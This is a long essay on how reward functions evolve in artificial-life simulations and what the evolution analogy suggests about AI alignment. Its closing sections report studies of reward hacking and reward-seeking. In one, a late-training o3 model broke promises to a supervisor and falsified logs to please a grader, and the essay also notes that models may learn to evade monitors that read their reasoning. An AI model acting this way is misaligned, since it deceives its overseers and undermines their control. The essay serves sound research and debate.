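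But innate fear wasn't necessary for survival in this world. In seeds 2 and 4, populations made up mostly of prey that liked the sight of predators lasted more than ten million steps. Predators also may not have been a major cause of death. In the standard setting of the 2025 version, they ate only about 1% of prey, so a prey animal's attitude to them could have affected its success less than its ability to find food did.

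The simulation also leaves out the main alternatives to an innate fear. A real gerbil might flee from a jackal by reflex, without any reward or learning, but the simulated prey couldn't evolve a reflex because every newborn started with a random policy. A gerbil might also learn to avoid jackals from the pain of a torn ear, but the prey had no reward for injury, and a predator that caught one ate it. Because a weight for seeing predators was the only inherited means of avoiding them directly, the experiment can't show that fear would evolve in preference to reflexes or pain if all three were possible.

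Even the fear that evolved may be flawed, because the penalty depends on seeing a predator rather than on being near one. Prey see only what is in front of them, so the quickest way to end the penalty is to turn around. This often helps, because an agent that keeps moving after it turns will get further from the predator, but the penalty also stops for one that turns and stays where it is. The researchers acknowledge that fear based on sight was of limited use against predators that approached from behind. An agent with all-round vision or a sense of smell would have to move away from the predator to end the penalty, and fear might then evolve more reliably.

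### How much of the world did the researchers design?

The programmers made food a source of energy and made energy the key to survival and reproduction, but these rules don't give any agent a reward for eating. They play the part of physics and physiology, and a real gerbil faces similar ones. An agent with a negative food weight receives punishment for every meal, and nothing in the program corrects it. The objection that the reward for food was built in from the beginning is therefore weak, and the experiment does explain something that had to be assumed in the hungry-thirsty experiments.

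Other choices matter more, including how much energy the agents use. In ten trial runs of about a million steps for each setting, Kanagawa and Doya found that doubling the energy needed to stay alive wiped out nine of the ten populations, and doubling the energy needed to move wiped out all of them. They chose lower settings, at which every population survived, because evolution stops if everyone dies. A population whose first rewards are random needs a world easy enough to survive in until better rewards appear, but the small world was so easy that better rewards hardly appeared. The clearest results come from conditions between these extremes, which the researchers had to find by trial and error. A new lineage in nature won't necessarily start out in such conditions.

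Bredeche and colleagues describe a similar issue in robotics, where changing the supply and value of energy leads robots to evolve quite different behaviour. Even without a fitness function, whoever sets the food supply and the energy that actions use strongly influences what selection favours.

The researchers also chose what a reward could respond to. Evolution had to find two numbers in the first study and four in the second, and each was already tied to something relevant, such as food or a predator. The agents' sensors reported predators and prey separately, so no lineage had to evolve the ability to tell them apart. A gerbil's eye has no separate channel for jackals, so Batali and Grundy's criticism of the inputs in Ackley and Littman's world applies here too.

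The rewards also could not depend on the agent's own condition. A meal gave the same reward to a full agent as to a starving one, although the agents could sense their energy and use it to choose what to do. It would be easy to add another evolvable weight for changes in the agent's energy. If that weight became positive, the agents would have evolved something like hunger and pain, and researchers could test whether they still evolved separate rewards for food and separate fears of what might hurt them.

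## Can a population revise its rewards without any stated measure of success?

Kanagawa and Doya's agents kept the reward weights they were born with, and only random mutation made a child's weights differ from its parent's, so useful changes arose only by chance. Bailey tried a more direct method called RULE (Reward Updating through Learning and Expectation), which sets no target for the population to reach. What happens during a mother's life determines whether each of her child's weights goes up or down.

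### How a child's rewards depend on its mother's life

The simulated animals, which Bailey calls Ents, live for up to 200 seconds and make 50 decisions a second. They eat plants, pick up objects, and breed when one Ent touches another that is ready to give birth. At each step an Ent receives this reward:

r = w_food × (food eaten) + w_birth × (offspring) + w_pain × (pain) + Σ wⱼ × (change in item j)

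The last term covers four things that Ents can hold or give to each other, one of which is coins. All the weights except the one for pain can change between mother and child. An Ent also inherits an *expectation* from its mother, which is the amount of reward it should have gathered from each source by a given age. When an Ent gives birth, the program does the following for each source:

1. It adds up the reward that the mother has gathered from that source so far.
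2. It compares this total with her inherited expectation for her age.
3. If the total is higher, the child inherits a slightly larger weight and a slightly higher expectation.
4. If the total is lower, the child inherits a slightly smaller weight and a slightly lower expectation.

Suppose a mother has a coin weight of 0.30 and expects 6 units of reward from coins by the age of 70 seconds. At that age she has picked up 25 coins, which gave her 25 × 0.30 = 7.5 units. Her child's coin weight is therefore 0.30 + 0.0114 = 0.3114. If she had picked up only 15 coins, her total would have been 4.5 and the child's weight would have been 0.2886. The totals are invented, but 0.0114 is the step Bailey used for coins. The step is the same size however far she is from her expectation, so a weight of 0.30 needs about 26 reductions in a row to reach zero.

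This procedure does not measure whether coins helped the mother. Their effect on her shows up in how many children she has. Suppose half the mothers gather more coins than expected and have one child each, while the other half gather fewer, spend the time eating, and have two each. A third of the children then inherit an increase of 0.0114 and two thirds inherit a decrease of 0.0114, so the average weight falls by 0.0038 per generation. Bailey compares the process to a majority vote.

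### Inheriting experience

Inheritance of what parents acquired during their lives is called *Lamarckian*. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (2026) models it as learning that, in each generation, moves a lineage's behaviour a fixed fraction of the way towards the best behaviour. RULE is less reliable because its steps go towards whatever the mother did more of than expected, even if it harmed her.

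A parent's experience is useful to a child only if their environments are alike. In *Lamarckian Inheritance in Dynamic Environments*, de Bruin, Glette and Ellefsen (2026) bred simulated soft robots that inherited either the control settings their parents had learned or the ones their parents had started life with. Inheriting learned settings did worse only when successive environments called for conflicting behaviour and the robot couldn't tell which one it was in, as when the direction of the goal switched every generation. Giving the robots a sensor for the direction restored the advantage of inheriting learned settings. De Bruin and colleagues also cite an earlier simulation by Sasaki and Tokoro, in which food could switch between safe and poisonous. Populations that passed on less of what they had learned adapted better.

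Conditions in Bailey's experiments favoured inheriting experience because they changed gradually and in one direction. If coins had alternated between nourishing and poisonous every generation, each revision would have come one generation too late.

### Too many coins

Collecting coins takes an Ent's time and energy and brings it no benefit. Bailey gave coins a starting weight of 0.30 so that the Ents would collect them anyway. The simulation dropped a batch of coins every ten seconds. When the Ents could neither learn nor revise their rewards, constant batches of up to 30 did no harm, but with batches of 50 or more the population died out in every run. The Ents spent so much time on coins that they ate and bred too little.

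Bailey then started with ten coins per batch and increased the supply steadily, to 107 (slow) or 150 (fast) after 10,000 seconds. Runs lasted up to 20,000 seconds, with 10 or 12 runs for each combination of conditions. The "genes" in this table set bodily traits such as size and lifespan:

| What could change | Slow increase | Fast increase |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | All died out, after 6,192 s on average | All died out, after 5,020 s |
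| Genes | All died out, after 4,940 s | All died out, after 3,920 s |
| Policy | All died out, after 9,970 s | All died out, after 7,925 s |
| Policy and genes | All died out, after 8,930 s | All died out, after 5,940 s |
| Policy and reward weights | 8 of 10 survived | 10 of 12 survived |
| Policy, reward weights and genes | 9 of 12 survived | All died out, after 7,340 s |

Learning with fixed rewards delayed the collapse by about 60% on these averages (Bailey's text gives about 50%) but never prevented it. When the reward weights could change too, most populations survived. In the survivors, the coin weight fell to 0.03 or 0.04, while the weights for food and births ended near their starting values. These Ents still picked up nearby coins, but they didn't leave food or mates to get them.

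These populations survived "well beyond" 50 coins per batch according to the journal version, and beyond 250 according to Bailey's 2024 preprint. The higher figure is plausible because the supply would have reached 290 by the end of a fast run if it kept rising at the same rate.

The fall in the coin weight is encouraging because the growing supply of coins pushed the weight up. As coins became more common, it became easier to gather more coin reward than expected, which raises the weight. In some lineages the weight did rise for a while. Bailey attributes the overall fall to the keenest collectors having fewer young.

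However, one fall in the coin weight can lead to another. A daughter with a lower weight gets less reward from the same number of coins, so she is more likely to fall short of her expectation and pass on an even lower weight. Bailey found that when the steps were too large, the weights always reached their upper or lower limits. It therefore matters whether the same algorithm could raise the weight when coins were useful.

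Fixed rewards also may not have caused the extinctions. Bailey notes that an Ent could have earned more under the original rewards by collecting fewer coins and living longer, but the populations died out before they discovered this. The discount factor probably made it harder to discover. At 0.99 per step and 50 steps per second, the penalty of 1 for an early death counts for less than a single coin if the death is more than about 2.4 seconds away. Starvation takes longer than that, so the penalty gives a learner little reason to stop collecting. With a discount factor closer to 1, populations with the original rewards might have survived.

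### When bodies evolve too

Letting the genes evolve shortened the populations' average survival in all four comparisons without reward revision. With reward revision, the effect depended on how fast the coins increased.

In the slow case, the Ents evolved to be smaller and shorter-lived. Their average maximum mass fell from 25 kg to 13.6 kg and their maximum age from 200 seconds to 118. The populations grew to be the largest in any of the experiments, and they eventually collected nearly all the coins again without dying out. In the fast case, all 12 populations died out, slightly sooner on average than those that learned with fixed rewards and fixed genes.

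Bailey suggests that mutations that help an Ent have small effects, while harmful ones can seriously damage a population already under stress. Once numbers start to fall, there are more coins for each remaining Ent, and the problem gets worse. The genes' average values hadn't changed much by the time of the collapse, but individual values varied about 25% more. This explanation also fits the shorter survival in the four comparisons without reward revision.

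### Vitamins, poisons and unfamiliar objects

Bailey tested whether the weights would follow an object's actual effects by turning the coins into "vitamins", which add energy and make reproduction more likely. All 12 populations survived. The coin weight rose to its maximum of 1, in about 4,000 seconds for strong vitamins and 8,000 for weak ones. The weight for eating fell from 0.3 to 0.13 or less, as the Ents came to live mainly on vitamins. This is good evidence that the algorithm doesn't simply push the coin weight down.

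Bailey also turned the coins into poisons. A weak poison took 0.5 units of energy from an Ent and halved its chance of reproducing. When the supply of weak poison increased slowly, nine of 12 populations survived, and their coin weight fell to about 0.01. A strong poison took 2 units and cut the chance by 90%. When its supply increased quickly, all 12 populations died out. Bailey attributes the extinctions to the speed of the increase, but the poison was also much stronger, so the experiment can't separate their effects.

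The last test began with a new population that had never seen a coin and had a coin weight of 0.001. The weight stayed close to zero when Bailey introduced ordinary coins, but with vitamins instead, it started to rise within about 2,000 seconds and reached its maximum after about 15,000. Revision can therefore switch on a reward for something new, as long as the reward function already has a term for it. Bailey discusses letting the reward function gain new terms but leaves open how.

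### One policy for every Ent

Bailey chose the starting weights by trial and error and trained the Ents on them before the experiments began, restarting the world each time a population died out. Births had a weight of 1 from the beginning. Unlike Kanagawa and Doya's agents, which had to discover that food is good, these populations didn't have to discover the value of food or offspring, because RULE started with rewards that already worked.

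An Ent that dies before its maximum age also receives a penalty of 1, which revision can't change. The survivors can learn from this penalty because all Ents share one neural network.

The shared network's inputs include what an Ent sees, how close it is to starving and how many coins it holds, but Bailey doesn't list the Ent's reward weights among them. An Ent with a coin weight of 0.35 will therefore behave just like one with a weight of 0.25 in the same situation. A child's revised weight can change its behaviour only by slightly changing how the shared network is trained.

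So an Ent can't have more young than its neighbours *because* it inherited a lower coin weight. More likely, some Ents happened to live away from the coins and so had more young. Their young were born beside them, so they tended to have similar lives and pass on further cuts to the coin weight. As low weights became more common, the shared network learned to pursue coins less. The population did revise its rewards, but not through competition between individuals with different goals. Giving each Ent its own network, or adding its reward weights to the inputs of the shared one, would show whether RULE can also revise rewards through such competition.

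### Reward functions as programs

RULE can only adjust the size of rewards that a programmer has listed. In Habitats, a system from Google DeepMind, the whole reward function can change. Each individual consists of a short program that calculates a reward, and a policy trained on that reward. Bolouri and colleagues start with three or four such pairs and repeat this cycle:

1. Each new policy learns from its own reward program, starting from scratch. Older policies stay as they are.
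2. The system tests every policy on every reward program in the population.
3. A pair survives if no other policy scores higher on its reward program than its own policy does, and if its own policy also beats random actions.
4. A language model, the Planner, looks at the results. It decides how many new programs to add, chooses up to three parents for each, and describes what the new program should reward.
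5. A second language model, the Mutator, writes the new programs.

In one of the test worlds, an agent moves cards numbered 1 to 8 between a deck, its hand and three places on a table. Nobody has given it a game to play. Suppose the population has three reward programs, for cards in ascending order, for ascending cards with equal gaps, and for three cards of the same number. The policies might score as follows:

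| Policy trained on | Score for ascending order | Score for equal gaps | Score for matching cards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascending order | 8 | 3 | 0 |
| Equal gaps | 9 | 7 | 0 |
| Matching cards | 0 | 0 | 6 |

The program for ascending order dies out because the policy trained on equal gaps is better at producing ascending order than the program's own policy. The other two programs survive if their policies beat random actions. In one run, a policy trained on a more complicated arithmetic game similarly displaced four specialists, including one for sorting cards. The range of behaviours shrank until new programs widened it again.

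Habitats also ran in three simulated physical worlds. In one, where the standard task is to run forwards, different programs led the same body to gallop backwards, crawl on its belly or jump on the spot. In another, where the usual task is to balance a pole, one program rewarded the agent for letting the pole hang down while moving at a steady speed.

Bolouri and colleagues measured diversity on a scale from 0 to 1, by how differently the policies scored across the population's reward programs. The final populations averaged 0.38, compared with 0.22 without the Planner and 0.16 when the Mutator wrote each program without any parent programs as input. These numbers aren't strictly comparable, because they measured each method's diversity with that method's own reward programs.

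A fairer comparison used ten card games that the researchers had fixed in advance. For each method, they froze 15 of the evolved policies and trained a new agent to choose among them at every step. On three of the ten tasks, the agent that used policies from Habitats did better on average after 10,000 practice games than an agent trained from scratch did after 20,000. It did equally well on five and worse on two. This comparison leaves out the computation needed to evolve the 15 policies. The agents that used policies from the other two methods did somewhat less well.

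### Is a survival test a fitness function in disguise?

A fitness function scores candidates, and the scores decide which ones remain. Habitats has one by this definition. It gives a reward program 1 if the program's own policy is the best at it and beats random actions, and 0 otherwise. Only programs with a score of 1 survive. Bolouri and colleagues state the formula explicitly, and it includes no preference between tasks, such as sorting cards and matching them. The test favours any reward that an agent can master within the training time and that no other policy masters better.

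Whether a reward program survives this selection has little to do with whether its reward is good for the agent. Consider a program that gives 1 point whenever the agent passes instead of moving a card. Its policy will learn to pass every time, which no other policy can beat, and random actions include a pass only about one time in nine. The program would therefore survive in every generation, whereas a gerbil with a similar reward for sitting still would starve.

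The researchers' preferences also affect which programs get written. They ask the language models for a "SIMPLE and interesting" objective and tell the Planner to explore more boldly when diversity is low. In the card world, replacing the usual language model with the most capable one they tested increased the final diversity by 62%. The range of rewards therefore depends on the language model as well as on selection.

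Other systems without a fitness function raise the same issue. In *Genesis*, Sharma (2026) describes a simulation of evolution after "complete fitness removal". No single number ranks the agents, but the program still relies on the designer's view of what counts as doing well. It compares agents on energy efficiency, resource acquisition and the stability of their interactions, and favours an agent that is at least as good as another on all three and better on one. It also adjusts how harsh the world is to keep 70–90% of the population viable, and brings back old genotypes when novelty runs low. Seven of 12 runs kept producing lasting genetic changes. Without either of the last two mechanisms, the failure rate rose from 42% to over 90%.

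*Possible Laws for Artificial Life Evolution* goes further and argues that a fitness function exists wherever there is selection. If every outcome were equally likely, the function would be constant and nothing would evolve. This is true in the sense that an observer can always describe selection with a function, such as the number of young each kind of Ent tends to leave. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018) uses the term more narrowly, for an automatic criterion that reflects what a researcher wants to evolve. By that definition, a simulation of natural selection has no explicit fitness function.

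One way to apply the narrower definition is to ask what would happen if someone deleted the scoring. Nothing would ever die in Habitats, but an Ent in Bailey's world would still die when its body wasted away, because the program never compares Ents to decide which ones live. Bailey chose the initial rewards by hand but left survival to the simulated world, whereas Bolouri and colleagues let language models write the rewards but chose the test for survival themselves.

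A programmer who leaves survival to a simulated world still has a great deal of influence. Taylor (2014), in *Evolution in Virtual Worlds*, describes Tierra, Thomas Ray's simulation of computer programs that copy themselves. Some programs evolved into short parasites that could reproduce only with the help of longer programs. Ray believed freely evolving creatures would discover "implicit fitness functions that we would never think of". But Taylor points out that parasites were possible only because Ray's programming language let one program use another's code.

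Bailey discovered this influence by accident. An early version of the simulation had a sign error in the energy cost of movement, so that moving backwards added energy. The Ents soon stopped eating and travelled backwards in tight circles as fast as they could.

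## What does the gap between evolved rewards and fitness say about training AI?

People who use contraception get the reward that evolution attached to sex without producing the offspring that caused the reward to evolve. Many people in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue what their developers intend, treat this as a warning. They argue that selection favoured fitness but produced humans who care about sex, food and friendship. Developers who train an AI system to score well on some measure may likewise get a system that cares about something else.

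### The analogy as an argument about AI

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) sets out the argument using the term *optimizer* for a system that searches internally through possible plans or outputs for ones that score well on an objective it represents. A bottle cap keeps water in the bottle but isn't an optimizer, because it doesn't search for anything. Training is an optimizer, since it searches through possible settings of a neural network. The network it finds might also be an optimizer, with an objective of its own. The paper calls the problem of making the network's objective match the training objective *inner alignment*.

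In their example, an agent gets a reward for reaching a door, and every door in its training mazes is red. An agent that wants to reach doors and one that wants to reach red things would get the same reward in all of those mazes. They would behave differently only when the doors are blue and something else is red, because the second agent would then navigate skilfully to the red object instead of a door.

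Hubinger and colleagues use evolution as an example from another field. Selection searched through organisms with fitness as its objective. It produced brains that can themselves search through plans, and most people don't plan to make their genes more common. They mention the decision not to have children as a possible result. In a footnote, they say the comparison won't stand up to intense scrutiny and is only "an evocative analogy (and, to some extent, an existence proof)". Their main arguments about AI don't depend on it.

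### Is fitness anything like a training reward?

Some critics object that selection has no fixed objective. Suppose that in a sooty city, where birds easily spot pale moths, each light moth leaves three surviving offspring and each dark moth leaves four. If the two kinds start equally common, about 88% of the moths are dark after seven generations. When the air clears, selection favours light moths again. These offspring counts measure how strongly selection favours each colour at the time. The critics therefore find it misleading to say that selection was "optimizing for fitness", because it favoured first one colour and then the other. Someone who trains a network to classify pictures, by contrast, keeps the same criterion throughout.

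Defenders of the analogy reply that the colours didn't change at random, because selection always favoured whichever colour helped moths survive and reproduce. The behaviour that earns reward can also change during training. When a program learns a game by playing against copies of itself, a tactic may win early on and fail once the copies have learned to counter it, although the reward for winning never changes.

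A related objection is that calling both fitness and a training reward a "reward function" makes the two processes sound more alike than they are. One of the simplest methods of training a policy works like this:

change to the network = learning rate × return × (the direction that makes the chosen action more likely)

A return of 2 reinforces the action before it twice as strongly as a return of 1 would, and a negative return makes the action less likely. The return directly changes what this particular network does next, whereas fitness never adjusts an individual this way.

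This objection is correct about the words, but the analogy can do without them:

1. In past conditions, certain drives led to surviving offspring, and selection preserved them for that reason.
2. Conditions changed.
3. The drives are still there, but they now have different effects.

None of these three steps requires fitness to be a reward or a single fixed target. They support the fairly weak conclusion that a system trained to do one thing may not keep doing it in new conditions. They don't establish the much stronger conclusion some writers draw, that an advanced AI system will *probably* depart so far from its training objective that the result is a catastrophe.

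Critics of the stronger conclusion also question how much people have changed. Selection gave humans several drives, including a desire for sex and children and an urge to look after those children. People have always weighed these drives against other things. Devices like condoms are at least 5,000 years old, according to Jacob Cannell's essay *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* (2023), and foraging peoples kept their families small long before modern contraception. If humans still pursue the mix of things that selection favoured, an AI system trained for one thing might stick to it fairly reliably.

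Old drives can lead to very new behaviour. Fear of death and curiosity are ancient, but only recently could people act on them by eradicating smallpox. The less a drive specifies how to satisfy it, the more a capable agent's actions can change when its options change. We approve of eradicating smallpox, but developers can't assume they would approve of what an AI system's drives led to in circumstances its training never included.

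### Many lifetimes or one training run

Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, objects to the structure of the comparison. The "sharp left turn" is a predicted moment when an AI system's abilities suddenly leap forward and its good behaviour fails to carry over. Pope estimates that a brain updating itself twice a second makes about 1.2 billion updates in a 20-year generation. Selection then makes one small change to the genes, and death wipes out what the individual learned, except for anything passed on through culture. AI developers, by contrast, normally adjust one large network directly and repeatedly, and keep the result.

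There are therefore two ways to compare humans with AI systems:

| | Evolution as the training | A lifetime as the training |
|---|---|---|
| What does the shaping | Natural selection | Learning |
| What it favours | Fitness | Innate rewards, such as those for food and sex |
| What it produces | Innate rewards and a brain that can learn | An adult's habits and desires |
| Example of a gap | A couple uses contraception | Someone refuses a drug that would feel good |

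Pope thinks the second comparison tells us much more about AI. *Reward Function Design*, by the AI researcher Steven Byrnes, gives the example of an addictive drug. The drug would produce a large reward signal, but many people avoid trying it because they don't want to become addicted. Their learned values differ from what their innate rewards would favour, so the second comparison also contains a gap, although a smaller and more familiar one.

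Pope adds that a child born today learns from scratch in the modern world, as a child born 50,000 years ago did in the ancient one. They are two separate training runs, so it isn't surprising that they turn out differently. On this view, modern humans aren't an example of a trained system that behaves differently in a new environment.

This is right about what people learn, but not about what they inherit. If someone moved Kanagawa and Doya's agents to a world where the usual food was poisonous, each newborn would learn afresh, but its inherited reward weight for food would lead it to learn to eat the poison. Innate human rewards likewise evolved in conditions very different from today's. The contraception example is about those rewards, so this part of Pope's argument doesn't refute it. But ordinary AI training has no close counterpart to the arrangement in which one process builds the rewards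 and another learns from them.

Pope concludes that we should stop citing evolution in forecasts of AI development, even as an illustration. If one car maker's vehicles explode because it uses landmines as hubcaps, Pope says, other car makers have nothing to learn from the explosions. *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence* calls this quite a leap, because the same standard would rule out most arguments from comparable cases. *We don't understand what happened with culture enough* challenges the biology, including the claim that animals lose everything they have learned when a generation dies. For example, a young gerbil that follows its mother to the seeds keeps some of what she learned.

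AI training has also changed since Pope wrote. Developers now train models to produce long chains of reasoning before they answer, and some people have asked whether each chain is a bit like a lifetime, since a lot happens in it before training adjusts the network once. The resemblance is limited because the network doesn't return to a random state after each chain. Developers can also base the adjustment on the reasoning as well as the final answer, while natural selection has no access to what an animal saw or thought.

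### Success by evolution's own measure

Cannell accepts the comparison with evolution but thinks it supports the opposite conclusion. Whatever evolution favours, it must be related to how many copies of the genes exist. By that measure, Cannell estimates, humans have done more than 10,000 times as well as a typical species of great ape. If intelligence tended to stop brains from promoting fitness, we might also expect to find the ruins of species whose intelligence led them to stop reproducing. We have found none, though Cannell acknowledges that we couldn't have found our own.

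One reply in the discussion of Cannell's essay is that this uses the wrong measure. Selection favours genes that become more common *relative to their rivals*, whatever happens to the total. Suppose that a gerbil without a certain gene leaves 1.2 surviving young when nobody has the gene (counting each pup as half its mother's and half its father's). Carriers always leave 0.1 more than non-carriers, so the gene takes over, but as it spreads, everyone's number falls by up to 0.4. A population that was growing by 20% per generation ends up shrinking by 10% and heading for extinction, even though selection worked as usual.

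By the relative measure, most people pass up obvious opportunities to have more children. A man could have hundreds by donating sperm, with little effort, but few men try. The same critic objects to taking an extreme outcome and declaring that the search was for that outcome all along, since by that reasoning no process could ever count as having failed.

Cannell answers that the exact measure doesn't matter as long as humans score well on any reasonable one. But the choice of measure matters a great deal for judging what happens next. If people one day copied their minds into computers and stopped having children, they would fail totally on a measure that counts DNA molecules, but perhaps triumph on one that counts any copy of the same information. The history of life so far fits both measures equally well, much as one gerbil's behaviour fits many reward functions.

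The disagreement arises partly because Hubinger and colleagues were describing what people aim at, while Cannell is describing how things have turned out. Humans can be extremely numerous without caring about their genes. A developer would want to know both a system's aim and its results, since a system with the wrong aim might produce good results for a long time and then stop doing so when its circumstances changed.

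The single example of humans is enough to show that a process can select for one thing and produce minds that pursue others. It can't show how often to expect such a gap in AI systems, or how large it would be, because humans are one outcome of a process that differs from training in several important ways. For example, the human gap arose because our ancestors had too few births to learn from and knew nothing about genes. An AI system in training, by contrast, receives a score for every attempt and may have read a great deal about how developers score AI systems, so it could end up with a very different kind of gap.

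### Innate drives as a model for reward design

Byrnes doubts that we can learn much from evolution about how often training goes wrong, but thinks AI developers could learn from evolved rewards. Most people aren't ruthless, even when they could get away with it. Byrnes takes this as evidence that some reward functions produce agents that care about others, and wants researchers to find out how human reward functions do this.

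Byrnes objects that most reward functions in AI depend only on what is visible from outside. A penalty for lying then works in practice as a penalty for getting caught. A system that gets rewarded for a successful lie learns that successful lying is good. Byrnes expects this to lead eventually to systems that behave well only while they have to.

Human social drives seem to depend partly on what a person is thinking. You can feel bad because you believe that a distant friend is suffering, or proud because you imagine what your friends would say if they saw you. Byrnes suggests that parts of the brain detect signs of such thoughts and turn them into reward signals. Rewards for novelty, like the one that led simulated agents to search one corridor after another for worms, also depend on the agent's internal record of what it has done.

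Byrnes uses the example of a spider to explain the advantage. The genome can build a detector that produces a penalty when a big spider is in view, but it can't directly detect a spider that is nearby and out of sight. If the penalty depended only on the view, you would learn to end it by closing your eyes. Kanagawa and Doya's prey evolved a fear with this flaw, since an animal could switch it off by turning around. Byrnes says humans avoid the flaw because the system that produces the penalty has learned to respond to the *thought* of a spider.

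A second difficulty is deciding how closely an agent's desires should match its reward function. An agent that learns the function too well will exploit any mistakes in it. For example, if human approval is part of the reward, the agent might threaten people until they approve. Stopping the learning early could prevent this, but the agent's desires would then depend on what it happened to experience first, and might generalize oddly to new situations. Byrnes says he has no elegant solution to this, and no complete account of how human social drives work.

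The proposal also has a more practical problem, which is that developers need a way to read an AI system's thoughts in order to reward them. Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) of OpenAI warn in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* that when developers train against a model's written reasoning, or against detectors that read its internal activity, the model may get better at avoiding detection. Human brains may have the same weakness, since people are good at not thinking about suffering that would make them feel guilty. Such rewards can still work fairly well among people, who can usually check and punish one another, but it is less clear that they would restrain an agent much more powerful than those around it.

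### Do trained models pursue the grade?

Recent experiments test whether models learn to pursue their reward. Researchers call a model *reward-seeking* if its behaviour depends on what it believes the grader rewards, where the grader is whatever scores its work. This differs from *reward hacking*, which is getting a high score in a way the developers didn't intend. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) concludes that models increasingly cheat on tests and that successful cheating during training reinforces the behaviour. This is a serious problem, but it doesn't show whether the models are reward-seeking. A model might cheat out of narrow habit, for example by always skipping difficult tests, without considering the grader.

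A model that aims to please the grader is usually hard to tell apart from one that aims to do what its developers intend, because the two behave identically whenever the grader rewards the intended behaviour. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, separated the two by changing what models believed. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 model saved at different stages of reinforcement learning, before any safety training, and trained two copies of each on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and internal memos. One copy's documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task by any means and an OpenAI leadership that wants honesty. The other copy's documents swapped the two preferences.

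Each copy then had to promise a supervisor that it wouldn't use a certain file-editing tool, on a coding task that it could complete only by using the tool. This is how often it broke the promise:

| Version of o3 | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version followed the grader's preference over its developers' in both conditions. The documents made it keep its promises when it believed the grader wanted honesty, even though they also described leaders who preferred a finished task. They didn't make it dishonest, since it had broken the promise about 87% of the time before reading them. A second test, which gave the model a reason to falsify a log, showed a similar pattern.

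The researchers also tested harmless preferences, such as for single or double quotation marks in code. Across 14 coding tests, later versions followed the grader's preference more strongly when it conflicted with that of users, OpenAI's leadership or a fictional European law. The results changed much less during training when the documents set two of the other parties against each other, so the later versions probably weren't just better at absorbing documents. The increase was clear on some tests but uncertain on others, and the researchers don't know why.

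As a check, the researchers applied the method to models that others had trained to hack their rewards. The average shift towards the grader's preferred style was 86 percentage points in one model, compared with 33 in the original, and 15 points in another, compared with 2. In a less successful check, a model they had trained to please users still leaned slightly towards the grader on three of four tests, which they attribute mainly to weak training.

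Other evidence supports this. Schoen and Nitishinskaya found that o3 wrote more and more about rewards, graders and oversight as reinforcement learning went on, even in tests where its reasoning didn't get longer. According to Højmark and colleagues, Anthropic found signs of grader awareness in Claude Opus 4.8's internal activity in about 5% of training episodes, including some where the model wrote nothing about grading. When Anthropic suppressed the internal representation of the grader in a later model, Claude Fable 5, the model's behaviour changed and its training reward fell, so the representation was affecting what it did.

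How much of this remains in the models people use is less certain. On the log test, the share of o3's responses with reasoning about oversight fell from 54.9% late in reinforcement learning to 2.7% in the released model, and misbehaviour fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. Schoen and Nitishinskaya can't yet tell whether the model acquired better motives or stopped writing its reasoning down. On a test with an impossible coding task, such reasoning hardly declined. In a sample of ordinary ChatGPT traffic, they confirmed it in about 0.03% of the model's turns. One side of an exchange in *models may behave differently in graded episodes a tirade* argues from everyday experience that the models we use don't always seek reward, because a model that did would be less trustworthy and less ethical. That is a good reason to think reward-seeking depends on the situation, as Højmark and colleagues also say.

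The experiments also don't show what a reward-seeking model ultimately wants. It might value a high grade for its own sake, or seek one to protect some other goal from further training. *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* rejects the reassuring idea that o3 merely wanted a high score on the current task, and says of the model that "we can't tell what it is". Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* (2026) describes two more possibilities. A model might want training to reinforce each of its actions, or it might want developers to deploy it, whatever its reward. A model that wants to be deployed is probably the closest thing in AI to an animal that wants descendants.

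On balance, the evidence suggests that reinforcement learning can make a model pursue the grading signal itself, at least on tasks like those it trained on. This supports the general worry behind the evolution analogy, because the late version of o3 followed the grader rather than doing what its developers wanted. But the analogy differs from this case in an important way, because humans ended up pursuing proximal rewards and mostly ignoring fitness, the criterion that selected them, while o3 focused more on the grader as training went on.
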